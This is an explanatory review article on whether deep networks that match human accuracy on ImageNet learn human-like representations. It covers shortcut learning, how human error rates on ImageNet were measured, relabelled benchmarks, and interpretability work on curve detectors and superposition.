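# Whether deep networks that match or beat people on ImageNet have learned human-like representations

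## The claim, and what a human-like representation would be

A deep image classifier is a computer program that names what a photograph shows. It learns its rules from examples instead of having them written by hand. The standard test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and since 2015 some research groups have reported classifiers that make fewer errors on it than people do. A common explanation is that the classifiers work much as human vision does, finding edges first, then parts, then whole objects. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience have tested this explanation for about a decade and still disagree about it.

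### How a layered network turns pixels into a label

The program receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the red, green and blue intensities), and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, give the most popular function as f(z) = max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum, so a unit with a negative sum outputs zero. Without this bend at zero, each layer would compute only weighted sums, and a single layer could replace the whole stack.

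A layer's representation of an image is the pattern of activity that the image produces in that layer. The last layer has one unit per class. Each unit's activity is the score for its class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. In an example from the same review, a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

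Before training, the weights are arbitrary, and so are the scores. The training procedure runs a small batch of labelled images through the network and computes an error E, which measures how far the scores are from the desired ones. It then works backwards from the output layer to the input, using the chain rule of calculus to find how E would change if each weight increased slightly. It replaces each weight w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats the process with new batches until the average error stops falling. Because E measures only the final scores, the procedure doesn't specify what the units in the middle layers should respond to, and researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what they do respond to.

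Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version of the dataset that the field settled on in 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Some classes are much narrower than others, with 120 breeds of dog alongside T-shirts and manhole covers. The team found candidate photographs by entering the name of each class, in several languages, into image search engines, and then paid online workers to vote on whether each photograph contained the object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels. A label therefore records people's answer to a narrow question, such as whether there is a whippet in the picture, and includes no information about where the whippet is or what makes it one.

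Two network designs come up throughout the research. In a convolutional network (CNN), each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights, so a filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner detects it everywhere. Pooling units then take the maximum over a few neighbouring units, which makes the result insensitive to small shifts. Because each layer works on patches of the previous one, the area of the image that can influence a unit grows with depth. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on. The network computes from the image how much each patch should draw on each of the others. A CNN's preference for local structure is built in, but a ViT has to learn most of it from data.

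### Edges, parts, objects

LeCun and colleagues describe a hierarchy of features, where a feature is a property of images that a unit responds to. Features in the first layer typically mark edges at particular orientations and places. The second layer detects motifs, which are particular arrangements of edges. The third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. LeCun and colleagues argue that this works because natural images have the same structure, with edges forming motifs and motifs forming parts.

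The layers also have to group images by what they show, which can't be done by comparing raw pixels. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and surroundings may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may be nearly identical. A good representation has to place the Samoyeds close together and the wolf farther away.

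The review traces convolution and pooling to the "simple" and "complex" cells that neuroscientists had described in the visual cortex. It also compares the order of the layers to the path that signals take through the primate brain, from the early visual areas to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage most closely tied to recognising objects. These comparisons are mostly about architecture, and the review hedges its statements about features with "typically" and "may".

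*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) makes a bolder version of the claim, proposing that CNNs resemble human vision because they learn to represent shape as people do. It concludes from experiments on drawings, silhouettes and novel shapes that the networks' ability to recognise objects is related to this human-like sensitivity to shape. The belief spread well beyond those who had tested it, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) observes that benchmark success itself contributed to the perception that CNNs acquire human-like representations.

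### The inference from accuracy, and its gap

Written out, the reasoning behind that perception looks something like this:

1. People recognise objects accurately, and they do it with a layered representation that runs from edges through parts to whole shapes.
2. Some deep networks recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs as accurately as people do, or more accurately.
3. Systems that are equally accurate at a task rely on similar representations.
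4. Therefore these networks have representations similar to those of people.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premise 1 passes over a long dispute about how exactly people represent shape, and premise 2 is a matter of measurement. Most of the trouble is in premise 3. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call it the "same strategy assumption" and compare it to a mistake from animal psychology. Rats in a maze seemed to tell the walls apart by subtle differences of colour, which was odd, since rats have poor colour vision. It turned out that they were smelling the paint. (The story rests on a colleague's recollection of the early 1990s, but it illustrates the error well enough.)

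Ordinary testing does not reveal whether a network uses the same rule people would, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the positions changed. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would go by shape, but the network had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a CNN could not easily have learned to rely on position, because it applies the same filters everywhere. The example therefore shows that a network can in principle score well with a rule people would not use, but it is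 not evidence that ImageNet networks do this.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a case closer to ImageNet, in which a classifier must tell cows from camels and most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 test photographs, 500 of each animal. In 980 of them, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and in the other 20 the backgrounds are swapped. Classifier A uses only the animal's shape and fails on 20 photographs in which the shape is hard to make out. Classifier B uses only the background colour, answering "cow" for green and "camel" for beige, so it fails on the 20 photographs with swapped backgrounds. Both score 98%. If the photographs were edited so that every cow stood on sand and every camel on grass, classifier A would still score 98%, but classifier B would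 score 0%.

A real network could fall between these extremes. Suppose a third classifier uses the background on a randomly chosen share q of the images and shape on the rest. Its expected score on the ordinary test is 98% for any q, but on the edited photographs it is 98 × (1 − q)%, or 49% when q is one half. The ordinary score is therefore no evidence about q, even if the test includes more photographs of the same kind.

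Training cannot distinguish the two rules either, since both give an equally low error on the training images. Photographs from different sources would help. If 80% of cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the background is an unstable guide. But Arjovsky and colleagues note that the usual practice of pooling and shuffling data destroys this information. Russakovsky and colleagues gathered ImageNet's validation and test photographs by the same procedure as its training photographs, so any habits photographers have about where to photograph a cow will be present in all three sets.

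A defender could weaken premise 3 to say that success makes a human-like method likely, if not certain, because telling apart 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, is so demanding that few methods can work. This is reasonable, but its force depends on how many easily exploited regularities the photographs contain. Geirhos and colleagues expect large datasets to contain plenty. They recommend never crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains the result equally well. This rule concerns the burden of proof, and they say plainly that it does not rule out networks acquiring such abilities. Kubilius and colleagues, on the other side, write that categorising objects well "does not imply" representing them as people do, and they suspected their own networks of relying on the savannah to recognise lions. Neither side thinks accuracy can settle the matter, so both turn to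 other measurements.

### Four senses of "human-like"

Which measurements to make depends on what "human-like" means. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. But systems can agree in several respects, and a network might be human-like in one and not in another.

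People who call a network's representations human-like may mean that it detects the same features people do, with some units responding to horns and muzzles, for example, rather than patches of green. To test this, experimenters find or generate the images that excite a unit most. They can also measure how well a layer's activity predicts recordings from the visual cortex.

But a network can have a feature without using it. Its middle layers might contain a good muzzle detector to which the last layer gives almost no weight. A second sense of "human-like" therefore concerns the cues that determine the answer and the errors that result. One test is to remove a cue or set two cues against each other, as in the edited photographs above, and show the same images to people. Another is to map which regions of an image contribute most to the network's answer. Comparing errors image by image is also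 informative, even with unedited photographs. If classifiers A and B each get 20 photographs out of 1,000 wrong and their failures are unrelated, the expected number they both get wrong is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.4, so their mistakes hardly overlap even though their scores are identical. A human-like network need not ignore the background. Geirhos and colleagues cite findings that people react faster to an object in its usual setting, although a missing setting affects them much less than it affects networks.

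A separate question is whether a network shares people's invariances, which are the changes to an image that leave the representation, or at least the answer, the same. A person who sees a cow still sees a cow when the photograph shifts by a few pixels or picks up a little noise. A network can differ from people in two ways. Its answer may change when people notice no difference, and experimenters find such cases by searching for the smallest alteration that flips the label. It may also give the same answer when people see something completely different, as Classifier B does when it still answers "cow" after the cow is deleted and only the meadow remains. To find failures of this second kind in real networks, experimenters construct an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in a layer as a natural one, then ask people whether they can recognise it.

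Finally, there is similarity structure, which is how close together or far apart images lie in the representation. Given a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand, most people would presumably say the two cows belong together. In classifier B's representation, the two images on sand are neighbours. Researchers usually test similarity structure by collecting people's similarity judgements for many images, computing the distances between the network's activity patterns for those images, and correlating the two sets of numbers. This method doesn't require matching individual units to neurons or concepts, and it also works with brain recordings in place of judgements.

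Kubilius and colleagues explain that if a layer contains the information needed to group images in some way, a simple classifier trained on that layer can often produce the grouping, even when the layer itself arranges the images quite differently. An experiment that first fits an extra step to human data therefore tests a weaker claim than one that uses the layer's distances between images unchanged.

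### Where researchers stand

Kubilius and colleagues think that networks become human-like by learning to perform well. In their view, a network that learns to recognise objects in natural photographs also becomes sensitive to shape in the way people are, without being trained to. Geirhos and colleagues think that networks often reach high accuracy differently, by using whatever cues happen to predict the labels in a given dataset. Burgert and colleagues think the answer depends on the data and the training, because the features that networks rely on differ between training methods and between everyday photographs, medical scans and satellite images.

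These views lead to different predictions. If human-likeness comes with performance, more accurate networks should generally be more human-like. If networks become accurate by other means, accuracy can keep rising while human-likeness stays flat or declines. If human-likeness depends on data and training, equally accurate networks that were trained differently should differ in how human-like they are. The answer may also depend on what "human-like" means. For instance, a network could have early edge detectors like people's after almost any training, but match people's judgments of which objects are similar only after certain kinds of training.

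## Who is more accurate on ImageNet, people or networks

The argument from accuracy depends on networks recognising the objects in ImageNet photographs at least as well as people do. Claims that networks have outperformed people on this test go back to a human error rate of 5.1%, which was measured on one person.

### One annotator's 5.1%

Russakovsky and colleagues measured human top-5 error for the 2014 ImageNet challenge. Entrants in the challenge gave five guesses per image, and top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matches the listed label. To test people the same way, the team built a web page where the annotator saw a test image next to a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs per class, and picked five classes.

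Untrained people found labelling ImageNet images extremely hard, most often because they did not know that the right class existed. The study therefore relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, averaging about one a minute, although a dog breed could take several minutes. This annotator's error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014. The other annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had failed to spot the right class in the list.

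The human error rate could thus have been 5% or 12%, depending on how long the person practised. Even the 5% is imprecise, because it rests on only about 76 mistakes. The same person could easily have scored anywhere between 4% and 6% on another 1,500 images. Two people together did much better than either alone. On 204 images that both had labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong.

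The team also sorted the mistakes by cause. Confusions between similar breeds or species made up 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another 24% of the annotator's errors came from not knowing that a class was on the list, which is a matter of remembering names and has hardly anything to do with vision. 21% of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as the sunglasses on a standing person, and none of the annotator's did.

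### The claim of 2015

In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, and announced in the subtitle that they had surpassed human-level performance. That result came from an ensemble, which pooled the outputs of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation set, which is higher than the annotator's.

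The ensemble beat the annotator by 0.16 percentage points, which is equivalent to two or three photographs in 1,500 and far less than the uncertainty in the human figure. This is good evidence that the ensemble matched one practised person on this measure, but it is not evidence that it had overtaken people.

He and colleagues wrote that their ImageNet result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories that people recognise easily. Their system made no top-5 errors in 113 of the classes, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. It correctly identified a coucal and a komondor. They remarked that anyone can see these are a bird and a dog, but most people could not name the species or the breed.

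The networks' margin over people soon grew. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 3.57% in 2015, by the network ResNet, and 2.25% in 2017. It credits ResNet as the first to beat the human figure, though He and colleagues had already made that claim for their earlier ensemble. Sampling error in the human score can't explain the gap between that score, 5.1%, and 2.25%, but by then the error measure itself was a bigger problem for the comparison.

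### What one label per photograph leaves out

ImageNet gives each image one correct label, but many photographs show several of its classes. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph labeled "desk" that also shows a screen, a monitor and a coffee mug. Another is labeled "picket fence", but the fence is behind people in wedding clothes, and "groom", "gown", "suit" and "bow tie" are also ImageNet classes. Top-1 accuracy, which allows a single guess, counts "gown" as a mistake for the second photograph.

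Allowing five guesses makes some of the test too easy. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a network that recognises a turtle but can't tell one kind from another can list all five and be marked correct.

Multi-label accuracy goes back to one guess but accepts any label that reviewers judge correct. If pᵢ is the guess for image i and Lᵢ is the set of accepted labels, then

accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ],

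where n is the number of images and the bracket counts 1 when the guess is in the set and 0 otherwise. To build the sets, three members of the team collected the first guesses of 72 networks on 40,683 images. This gave 182,597 distinct guesses, and they judged each one right or wrong over three months. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet validation images had more than one correct label. Some classes also overlap by definition: "tusker" is a class of its own, so an African elephant with tusks belongs to two classes.

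The median network scored 8.9 points higher on multi-label accuracy than on top-1 and 7.4 points lower than on top-5. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so the older measures are adequate for comparing networks. Using them to compare a network with a person is riskier, because a network trained on ImageNet's labels can learn which of the objects on a desk is usually the labeled one, and a person taking the test has had far less chance to learn this.

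Some labels are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 wrong labels in 1,500 (about 0.3%), but Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), cite a later estimate of 5.83%. They also found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images have exact copies in the training set, each labelled differently there. In many of these cases both labels are defensible, which is another reason to accept more than one label per image.

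### Five trained labellers

Once they had the new label sets, Shankar and colleagues tested five people, labellers A to E, on 2,000 images. Half came from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer collection described below. They designed the training to address the weaknesses that Russakovsky and colleagues had identified. The labellers practised on dogs, monkeys and insects with immediate feedback, wrote a labelling guide with entries for 431 classes, and could consult 100 example photographs per class during the test instead of 13. The team also took advice from a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. The labellers finished in 28 days, spending a median of 26 seconds per image but up to 40 minutes on a few.

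All five labellers co-wrote the paper, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to put in the time. Labellers A, B and C had already seen the test images while judging the networks' guesses, so they might have remembered the answers. As a precaution, they stayed away from the data for six months. D and E had never seen the images, and E got the highest score on the ImageNet images, so memory is unlikely to explain the human results.

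It is harder to dismiss the worry that the test favoured the labellers. They wrote the guide that defined the classes, and after the test they reviewed which answers to accept. They did this without access to their own answers, and with random network guesses mixed in, but only people decided where the boundary between two classes should run. The human scores are best read as what people can achieve after months of study, and an ordinary person would score much lower.

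The three networks in the table are ResNet50, an older standard network, and AdvProp and FixRes, two of the strongest available in 2020. All figures are multi-label accuracy in percent.

| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 97.8 |
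| Labeller C | 96.2 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 92.3 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| ResNet50 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 75.7 | 72.8 |

On the ImageNet images, three of the five labellers beat the best network. The evidence that labeller E was really better than FixRes is modest (p = 0.037 in an image-by-image comparison). The first claims of superhuman accuracy, in early 2015, were premature by this measure, because networks from that time were 3 to 9 points behind the five labellers.

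Accuracy differs greatly between animals and inanimate objects, which make up 410 and 590 of ImageNet's classes. On objects alone, every labeller scored higher than they did overall, reaching 97.0% to 99.1%, while FixRes fell to 95.0%. Only ten images were mislabelled by all five people, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks failed on 27 images, 19 of which showed objects. On the ImageNet images that people labelled quickly, with a median time across the labellers of a minute or less, they scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, against 96.2% for FixRes.

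### A second set of photographs

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. It can be used to check how much networks gain from regularities shared by ImageNet's training and validation images. They found that even the best networks lost 11 points of top-1 accuracy on the new set.

Harder photographs or worse labels are unlikely to explain the networks' drop in accuracy on the new set, because people did about as well on it as on the original. Shankar and colleagues relabelled both sets and mixed the images together, so that their labellers saw them in random order. No labeller's accuracy fell by more than 0.9 points on the new photographs, and labeller C's rose slightly, while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points. Scores too close to 100% for a drop to show can't explain the human result either, since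 labeller A, at 91.9%, lost only 0.8 points.

More training data did not remove the drop either. FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram photographs and still lost 5.9 points on ImageNetV2. We would expect such a drop if networks rely partly on regularities specific to one collection of photographs, although the scores alone can't identify those regularities. Who is more accurate therefore depends on the photographs. In 2020 the best network was within two points of the best person on ImageNet but seven points behind on ImageNetV2.

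### Networks since 2020

Two years later the best networks had passed labeller E on the original images. Vasudevan and colleagues examined a vision transformer with 3 billion weights, ViT-3B, which made 676 apparent mistakes on the relabelled validation images. Five reviewers checked them all and found that 298 were correct, unclear or due to a bad label, which left 378 real mistakes. In one case the network had answered "cab" for a yellow car without a taxi sign. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, looked up its taxis and found that the answer was correct.

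Most of the network's real mistakes (78%) were confusions between similar things. In another 14%, the answer fit the surroundings but not the object, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer. The panel rated about 40% of the real mistakes as "major", meaning that anyone who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the network labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The ratings are the reviewers' judgement, but they suggest that a network can make fewer errors than an expert and still make some that an expert would not.

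Vasudevan and colleagues then rescored labeller E's answers with the updated labels and compared them with ViT-3B and a still more accurate network, Greedy Soups, on the same 1,000 ImageNet images:

| | All classes | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller E | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| ViT-3B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |

Greedy Soups is ahead of the person by 1.2 points overall, or about 12 photographs, entirely because it does better on animals. On objects, the person is still ahead by roughly one photograph, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The comparison covers only the original ImageNet images, so it does not show whether the gap on ImageNetV2 has closed.

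Human-level accuracy on ImageNet is no longer rare. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) scored hundreds of networks from a public library on the multi-label version of ImageNet. Of these, 111 (30%) fell within the confidence interval of the human scores, and 4, all from the EVA family, scored above it. The interval is fairly wide because the human scores come from only 1,000 ImageNet images, so a network inside it may be slightly better or slightly worse than a trained person. Linsley and colleagues argue that the most accurate networks have become worse models of primate vision, which is a separate question from who scores higher.

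More recent scores do not include a human comparison. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, leaving out most of the wild animals because they are hard to label. In 9.6% of the images the old label was not among the new ones, and another 4.3% showed nothing that belongs to any ImageNet class. EVA-02, the best network in their comparison, scored 90.1% with the old labels and 90.0% with the new. These scores do not contradict the higher ones above, because the images, classes and reviewers were different.

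Kisel and colleagues also tested five multimodal language models, which take text and images as input and answer in words. The best, GPT-4o, scored 76.4% with the old labels and 82.4% with the new. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o, o4-mini and several Gemini and Claude models did not come close to the best specialist systems on ImageNet and other standard vision tasks. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

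GPT-4o's six-point gain also helps to show that part of a specialist network's score on the standard test comes from predicting what ImageNet's labellers would have written, including their mistakes. Where the reviewers settled on a single label that differed from the old one, EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, was right only 27% of the time. GPT-4o, which had answered from a list of class names, was right 38% of the time. But the new labels also have errors. When annotators took a second look at disputed images, they adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside another label, in about half the cases.

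### In what sense networks are superhuman

Networks can be called more accurate than people only in a narrow sense. The best networks since 2022 name an acceptable class slightly more often than the best of five highly trained people when each gets one guess per photograph and the photographs come from the same source as ImageNet's. The networks' lead comes from telling animals apart, and on objects the two are about equally accurate.

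The networks' lead on animals may come more from training than from better vision. ImageNet alone gives a network nearly 1,300 training photographs per class, and the strongest networks also learn from far larger collections. The labellers had a few months and 100 examples per class, and Shankar and colleagues suspect that people would improve with more training. Still, the networks have learned to tell terriers apart, which is a visual skill however it is learned.

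Whether people or networks are more accurate hardly matters for the argument from accuracy. That argument requires only that networks match people, and the best networks do at least as well as people on photographs like ImageNet's.

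## What the units in each layer respond to

Accuracy can't show how a network recognises objects, so researchers have also studied what its individual units respond to. If the common account is right, units in early layers should respond to edges and units in later layers to parts and objects. In a CNN, researchers usually treat each filter as one unit and its output as a map with one activation for each position in the image.

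### The photographs that excite a unit most

The simplest way to examine a unit is to run many photographs through the trained network and look at the ones that activate it most. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this for an eight-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, collecting the top nine image patches for each unit.

To isolate the parts of a patch that activate the unit, Zeiler and Fergus ran the network in reverse. They kept one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and worked back down to the pixels. At each pooling step, they returned the value to the position of the maximum, which they had recorded on the way up. At each filtering step, they applied a flipped version of the same filter. The resulting image shows only the structures in the patch that contributed to the activation.

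In layer 2, units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had units for textures such as mesh, and one for printed text. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in various poses. LeCun and colleagues described roughly this hierarchy two years later.

The reverse projections showed that one unit in layer 5 responded to the grass in the background of its nine patches. The patches otherwise seemed to have little in common, so a researcher who looked only at the objects in the photographs would have misjudged the unit. Grass in the background could help a network guess that a photograph shows a cow.

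Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs to see which regions affected the network's answer. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the answer to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active unit in layer 5 responded to writing on the car, but covering a wheel affected the answer most. A unit can therefore be very active without determining the answer, though each example is a single photograph chosen as an illustration.

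In another test, researchers covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the network's activity changed from dog to dog, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In layer 5, the scores were 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for random places. By layer 7, the difference had almost disappeared. Five dogs is a small sample, but the result suggests that layer 5 represented eyes and noses as corresponding parts in different dogs.

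### Matching units to labelled concepts

When researchers name units by looking at pictures, the names depend on the researcher. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect images in which people have marked where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. The concepts include objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
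2. Run the images through the network. For each unit k, find the threshold Tₖ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, so that P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005. The regions above the threshold, scaled up to the size of the image, form the unit's mask M.
3. Compare M with the concept's mask L by dividing their overlap by their combined area, summed over the images: Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. If the best score for any concept is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

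The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit's mask and a concept's mask each covered 1,000 pixels, 77 shared pixels would be enough. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

"Network Dissection" applied its automatic labelling method to two versions of AlexNet, an early CNN. One was trained on ImageNet and the other to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In both, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and most detectors for objects and parts were in the fifth. People then checked the labels for the scene network by looking at the image regions that activated each unit. For 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer, they agreed with a description written by a human annotator. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group of people accepted 91% of the human descriptions.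 In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, so the method's list of concepts fit simple features poorly, even though people could describe them fairly well.

Some researchers had doubted that single units mean anything in particular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that individual units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the fifth layer's representation, which made each of the 256 new units a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so the original units were easier to interpret than random combinations.

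But the rotation didn't change what the network could do. If Q is the rotation, the next layer can apply the reverse rotation Qᵀ and receive the same input as before, so every answer stays the same. A rotation also preserves all distances between activity patterns, so the similarity structure is unchanged. Accuracy therefore can't guarantee that a network's units match human concepts. Two networks can give the same answers to every image and have the same similarity structure, even though one has many units that people can name and the other has few.

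### Optimised images and the curve detectors

Feature visualisation generates an image that excites a unit as strongly as possible, so it isn't limited to the photographs in a dataset. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* explains that the image starts as random noise. The program calculates how the unit's activation a would change with each pixel x, replaces x with x + η·∂a/∂x, where η is the step size, and repeats. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

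Without further constraints, the resulting image tends to be full of high-frequency patterns that people can't interpret, so researchers shift, rotate or rescale the image as it develops, or penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* points out that researchers adjusted these constraints step by step until people could make sense of the images, so some of the images' clarity comes from the method.

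Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented images generated to strongly activate units in GoogLeNet, and reported a progression from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) became the standard network for close study. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that networks contain meaningful features connected by interpretable circuits.

The most thorough test of a single type of unit is *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, which examines ten units in one of InceptionV1's early layers. The optimised images for these units always showed curves, even when the researchers pushed the program to produce varied results. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to each. Almost all the photographs that strongly excited the unit contained a curve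 at the right orientation. Images he had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity, weighted by strength. The rest came from images in other groups, though many of these turned out to contain faint curves he had missed.

The team also drew their own curves so they could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and angles had less effect than rounded shapes. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and the ten units together covered most of the circle. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then built a small network by hand on the same principles. Its units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did.

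This is good evidence that the network contains a feature people can name, because it doesn't depend on any one method. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that researchers had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. But the network's detectors are more fragile than human perception of curves. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

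Even in this network, naming a unit sometimes requires judgement. One unit in the next layer seemed to respond to upward-facing curves, with some odd activity at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but they admit that the choice is subjective.

### Several features in one unit

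Many units don't respond to a single nameable feature. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers generated many different images to excite this unit and found only cats and cars. If it were responding to a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, the images should also have included other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets.

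The usual explanation for units that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across several units. Suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates two of them. The layer can then represent six features, one for each possible pair. Each unit responds to three of these features, so it seems to have no single meaning when examined alone. If only units 1 and 2 are active, the image contains the feature assigned to that pair. If all four are active, the image could contain features 1-2 and 3-4, or 1-3 and 2-4, or 1-4 and 2-3. The scheme therefore works only when few features occur at the same time, which is often true of photographs, since most contain neither a cat nor a car.

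A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network designed to undo this mixing. It converts the layer's activity h, a list of n numbers, into a much longer list z in which only a few entries can be nonzero. It reconstructs the activity as ĥ = Wz + b, where each column of W is the activity pattern for one feature. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between h and ĥ. In the example with four units, a successful autoencoder would have six entries in z, one for each pair.

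*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports the results of applying an autoencoder to the early layers of InceptionV1. The ten curve units left gaps at some orientations, and the autoencoder found additional curve features that filled them. It also split some mixed units into cleaner parts. A network can thus contain a human-like feature that nobody finds by inspecting units one at a time, so finding few nameable units is weak evidence that such features are missing.

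### Whether people can predict what a unit does

Most of this evidence depends on researchers who had studied the networks closely. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether ordinary people could understand units, and whether units in newer networks were easier to understand. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The team collected over 130,000 responses for 767 units from nine networks, and about 76,000 of the responses passed all quality checks.

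When the nine exciting images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine networks, did at least as well as the newest designs. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, and the more accurate ones were no easier to understand. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million did not make networks easier to understand overall either.

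The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units. In the main test, the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the team made the test slightly harder by taking the photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the top. Performance dropped sharply, so people had a fair idea of what activated a unit most but a poor idea of its ordinary behaviour.

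This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that deeper networks have more concept detectors. They counted the distinct concepts in a layer, and a layer can contain more nameable units without its typical unit being any clearer. When they tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they found many more detectors, but the network's accuracy stayed about the same.

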